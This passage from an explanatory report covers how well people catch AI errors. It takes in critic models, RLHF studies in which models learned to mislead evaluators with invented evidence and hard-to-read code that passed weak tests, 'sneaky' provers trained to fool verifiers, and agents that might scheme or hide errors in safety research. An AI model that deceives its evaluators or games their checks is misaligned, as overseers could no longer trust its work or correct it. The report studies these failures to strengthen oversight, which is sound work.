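CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques found more real bugs but contained more false claims and trivial complaints, and the researchers could adjust the length to balance the two. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They more often kept or deleted the critic's comments than added their own, so they may have helped mainly by removing false alarms. The experiment scored written reviews, so it does not show whether people became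 better at deciding which code to accept.

The critics in these two studies are far weaker than current models, but newer studies still tend to leave out either false alarms or human evaluators. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best AI reviewer found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, the worst found 30, and all the reviewers together found 93. The test did not measure false alarms, which matter particularly when an organisation pools several critics. If each of five critics independently objects to 10% of correct passages, about 41% of correct passages will draw at least one objection. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) flags a piece of code if an AI objects to it in any of several readings, and reports both the false alarms and the errors found.

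In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), 17% and 18% of the flaws that two AI models reported in a software prototype were false alarms, compared with 0% to 14% for four human inspectors. The models reported, for example, missing feedback after a click, which nobody can judge from a screenshot.

False alarms do less damage when the critic only chooses what people should check. *ACT as Human* (2025) used AI critics to choose which AI-generated image labels people should review. On a set of about 50,000 images, the best critic sent people 2,692 labels that were already right, compared with 4,866 under random selection. People would still have to judge the selected labels for themselves, because someone who accepted every objection would only replace the first AI's errors with the critic's.

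### What makes assistance expose errors

One way to tell whether assistance exposes errors or passes them on is to compare the results with simple copying. Suppose people are right on a share a of the cases the AI gets right and on a share b of those it gets wrong. If they then copy the AI's answer in a share s of cases, chosen at random, their accuracy becomes

where the AI is right: a + s(1 − a)

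where the AI is wrong: b(1 − s)

Copying therefore corrects some proportion of people's wrong answers in the first group and replaces the same proportion of their right answers with wrong ones in the second. It can never raise accuracy where the AI is wrong. The table applies this to the three studies.

| Assistance | Wrong answers repaired where the AI was right | Right answers lost where the AI was wrong |
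|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | 28% | None |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 51% | 27% |
| Xu and colleagues, two candidate answers | 31% | None |
| Shi and colleagues, up to three candidate answers | 31% | 44% |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 51% | 40% |

These are net changes, and Shi and colleagues' figures combine very different tasks and use majority answers. Even so, their results look much like what would happen if people simply copied the AI's answers, or worse. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw reasoning and verdicts kept some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, but still lost about a quarter of their right answers. Copying cannot explain the results for people who saw only evidence.

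Participants in that study could open the web page, read the quoted passage and decide what it implied without trusting the AI's reasoning. Other kinds of assistance often didn't allow this. An explanation of why an answer is right doesn't provide an independent check if the same mistake produced both the answer and the explanation. Quoted evidence can still mislead people, because the AI chooses which passages to show. Someone who sees only quotations that support a false sentence may accept it more confidently than someone who searched alone.

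The effort of checking matters too. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they pointed people to the relevant part of a long text, where people could quickly confirm or reject the suggestion. Suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, such as working through nested logical expressions, where checking the AI's answer took as much work as solving the problem. People who could have solved these problems with care seemed to use the suggestion as a shortcut. By this reasoning, a critic that gives an input on which a program fails is more useful than one that only calls the program unreliable, because the evaluator can check the criticism by running the program.

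Nobody has yet shown that evidence without a verdict helps people catch an AI's confident errors, because the main test covered only sentences the AI was unsure about. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this assistance on confidently wrong answers, and suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. A direct test would randomly assign both new and practised evaluators to no assistance, evidence only, or evidence and a verdict. It would need enough confident errors to compare how often each group catches them, and enough right answers to check whether a group that catches more errors has simply become more suspicious.

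## When outputs are trained to win approval or no answer key exists

An error catch rate measures how well particular evaluators caught one model's errors. The next model may make different errors, especially if its developer trained it on evaluators' verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so a wrong answer that people accept earns as much reward as a right one.

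Evaluator B catches 24 of the 40 errors in 200 answers. Suppose 25 of the errors are visible, such as a sum that does not add up, and B catches 90% of them. The other 15 are hidden, such as a misread source, and B catches 10%. The developer trains the model on B's verdicts until only five visible errors remain. The 20 answers that no longer have visible errors might all be right, or ten might be right and ten might have hidden errors instead.

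| | Before training | 20 errors corrected | 10 corrected, 10 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 160 | 180 | 170 |
| Visible errors | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden errors | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Error catch rate | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 14 | 23 |

B accepts two fewer wrong answers than before training if the model corrects its visible errors, and seven more if it hides half of them. In both cases, accuracy rises and the catch rate falls, although B checks exactly as before. The agreement rate is the same in both, because B accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of hidden errors. B's verdicts therefore don't reward correcting an error more than hiding it.

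### A test with stories and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens to human evaluators. They trained two small models, one to answer two-option questions about long stories from QuALITY and one to solve programming problems. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and could consult the text. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

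For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% |
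| Stories, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the stories and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming, a relative increase of about 60% in each case. The abstract's figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are the increases in percentage points. The models' accuracy barely changed.

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rates therefore fell because the wrong answers had become more convincing, not because the model had corrected its easiest errors, as it did in the middle column of the earlier example. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the wrong answers as before. However, a rating of 50% confidence counted as a rejection, so some of the "caught" errors were answers that evaluators were unsure about.

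On the stories, the trained model invented better evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. On programming, its code was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first. One wrong program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused most of the effect.

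### The dispute over the findings

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off after a few hundred words. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. A model trained this way can still learn to give convincing answers, even though it can hardly learn to give correct ones.

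The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model, full-length stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered.

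Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. As in the earlier example, accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch, so we cannot infer from the 72% how the catch rate would have changed. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they do dispute that this experiment shows how much it happens in normal practice.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that popular training software often shortens inputs. They withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes some evaluators, but the people in their own study had the text.

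The programming result is harder to dismiss. Training shortened about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their overall error rate was barely statistically significant (p = .049).

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the model's use of misleading language. The trained model got the top rating on more than 80% of its answers and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. These figures describe what the model wrote and how much evaluators liked it, so they cannot replace a catch rate.

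### Training answers to be easier to check

Developers could also train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and worse at judging its work. In later stages of training, its solutions were largely unintelligible.

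This does not contradict the result that Wen and colleagues got by rewarding correctness. Training that doesn't reward a model for persuading people encourages it neither to disguise its errors nor to write clearly.

The alternative training method has several rounds, each with two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that do so.

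The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones. In the main human test, 75 people judged the helpful model's solutions, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy improved over the rounds until it matched their accuracy on the original model's solutions. By then the helpful model had become much better at maths, but it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

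In a pilot study with ten people, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions became harder to judge. Clear, orderly writing is therefore not in itself a sign that a solution is right.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. Together, the two models reached 56.9% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained with a method like the earlier one. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

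Both methods need problems with known answers during training. Developers have to hope that the trained models will also write checkable solutions for work that nobody can yet score.

### Substitutes for an answer key

The same problem affects measurement. Without an answer key, researchers cannot calculate a catch rate directly, and every substitute depends on an assumption.

| Substitute | What it assumes |
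|---|---|
| Planted errors | The AI's own errors are about as easy to catch |
| Easier tasks with known answers | Evaluators who do well on these also do well on harder work |
| Later verification | Missed errors come to light, and soon enough to matter |
| Experts who each rule out some answers | Each expert is reliable, and the possible answers divide neatly between their fields |
| Tests of understanding | People who understand the work notice its errors |

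Planted errors are a less reliable guide when an AI is trained on approval, because its own errors have been selected for getting past evaluators in a way that planted errors have not. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them (ROC area 0.993), but little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. A model trained in the sneaky role could supply planted errors that are closer to those that approval training produces.

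Easier tasks can at least resemble the real work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest two kinds. One is work that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. The other is research whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff, so the model cannot recall them. The evaluators must not know those results either.

Later verification can make evaluators look better than they are if some of the errors they miss go unnoticed. Suppose they reject 24 of 40 wrong answers, and experts confirm all 24 rejections. If only four of the 16 missed errors cause visible trouble, the evaluators appear to have caught 24 of 28 errors (86%), when they actually caught 24 of 40 (60%). An organisation can avoid this by following up a random sample of accepted work, not just the work that visibly fails.

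### Experts who can each rule out one answer

A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem is not the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial knowledge to estimate an AI's accuracy. For each question with K possible answers, they pick one answer at random and ask the expert in that field whether it is right. If the expert says no, they check whether the AI chose the answer that the expert ruled out. Then

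AI accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of these cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer.

With four options, a wrong AI answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one the expert rules out. If the AI picks the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, about 30% of its answers must be wrong. The formula gives the same result: 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% accuracy. At this accuracy, it takes nearly four times as many ruled-out answers as ordinary answer-key entries to get an equally precise estimate.

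On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated an AI's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% using ordinary labels. Its estimates were very noisy on a small set of financial reports with 16 possible industries. Yin and colleagues simulated the experts in these tests by generating their answers from the known ones, so the experts never made mistakes.

The method measures the AI's accuracy, not the evaluators' catch rate, but researchers could extend it to measure both. With four options, each wrong answer has the same one-in-three chance of being exposed, so the exposed errors are a random sample of all the AI's errors. Evaluators could judge these errors, mixed with other answers, without knowing what the experts had said. The share of these errors they rejected would estimate their catch rate on the AI's natural errors without a full answer key.

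Even occasional mistakes by the experts would distort that estimate. If the AI is right 70% of the time and experts wrongly rule out the true answer in 5% of the cases where they are asked about it, about a tenth of the "exposed errors" would actually be correct answers. The method also needs a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be turned into such a list, for example by asking engineers whether a bug comes from their part of a product.

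### Testing whether evaluators understand the work

Another approach is to test the evaluator's knowledge instead of the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it. They then spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They don't have to explain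 a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

The auditors try to find out what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned for the meeting. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its staff have closed the gap in their understanding.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share r of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

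1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90.

Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as a way to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and the audits could plausibly do that. But they may not predict how well people detect errors. People who cannot say what a program does are unlikely to find a subtle fault in it, but people who can explain it perfectly may still miss the fault because they share the mistaken assumption behind it. Researchers could test the link by giving people work with known errors and checking whether those who pass an audit catch more of them than those who fail.

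### Undetected errors in automated research

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a case in which all these substitutes could fail. Some developers hope to use AI agents to research how to make more powerful AI safe. The agents' work would feed into an overall estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The argument assumes that the agents themselves are not scheming and goes roughly as follows:

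1. The research includes many judgements with no clear test of correctness, on which people are systematically wrong. An example is how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.
2. Agents trained on human approval will make the errors that reviewers tend to miss, as well as some that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
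3. In other sciences, later work often exposes such errors. Here, an organisation might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous model.

Planted errors offer limited protection because researchers can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Good performance on easier tasks is reassuring only if it carries over to the hard task, which nobody can confirm without scoring that task. Later verification may come too late. Splitting the work between experts still leaves some judgements on which experts disagree.

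Errors can also arise when correct pieces of research are combined. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a model is scheming, and each would miss a scheming model half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is about 0.1%. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them would work if it were, that chance rises to about 10%. Evaluators could catch every error within the individual studies and still approve a conclusion that is far too confident.

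The argument is convincing as a warning against treating a good score on a substitute as proof of safety. But a bad score is still informative, because evaluators who miss most errors in easier work are unlikely to do better on harder work. An organisation can use bad scores to decide what it should not yet entrust to its reviewers.

Researchers can also test the substitutes. They could use recently completed research with known results to measure how well planted errors or audit grades predict the true catch rate, and whether the prediction gets worse as the work gets harder. Bowkis and colleagues recommend several experiments of this kind, including one where an AI hides errors in a collection of papers and people look for them with AI assistance. They also accept that splitting a task is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. None of this rules out a sudden failure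 beyond the range of the tests, so their objection still matters most for the most capable models.

### When to measure again

A new model needs a new measurement, even if the evaluators and their tools stay the same, and so does an old model after further training on people's verdicts. The best test mixes errors from the old and new models in random order, using cases the evaluators have not seen. If evaluators catch as many of the old errors as before but fewer of the new ones, the errors have changed. If they catch fewer of both, something has changed about the evaluators or their working conditions. In the pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, people judged the solutions round by round over a month, so nobody can separate the effect of the model's training from the effects of the judges' practice or fatigue.

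To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30%, researchers need only about 40 independent verdicts on wrong answers from each model. For the same chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50%, they need about 390.

A new interface needs a randomised comparison with the old one, even for a small change such as showing the AI's verdict next to its evidence or shortening the time limit.

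Evaluators also need retesting as they gain experience, because assistance that helped at first may stop helping, as it did in the study by Jain and colleagues. Experienced evaluators may have learned to look for the current model's typical mistakes, so a change of model could reduce their accuracy more than newcomers'.
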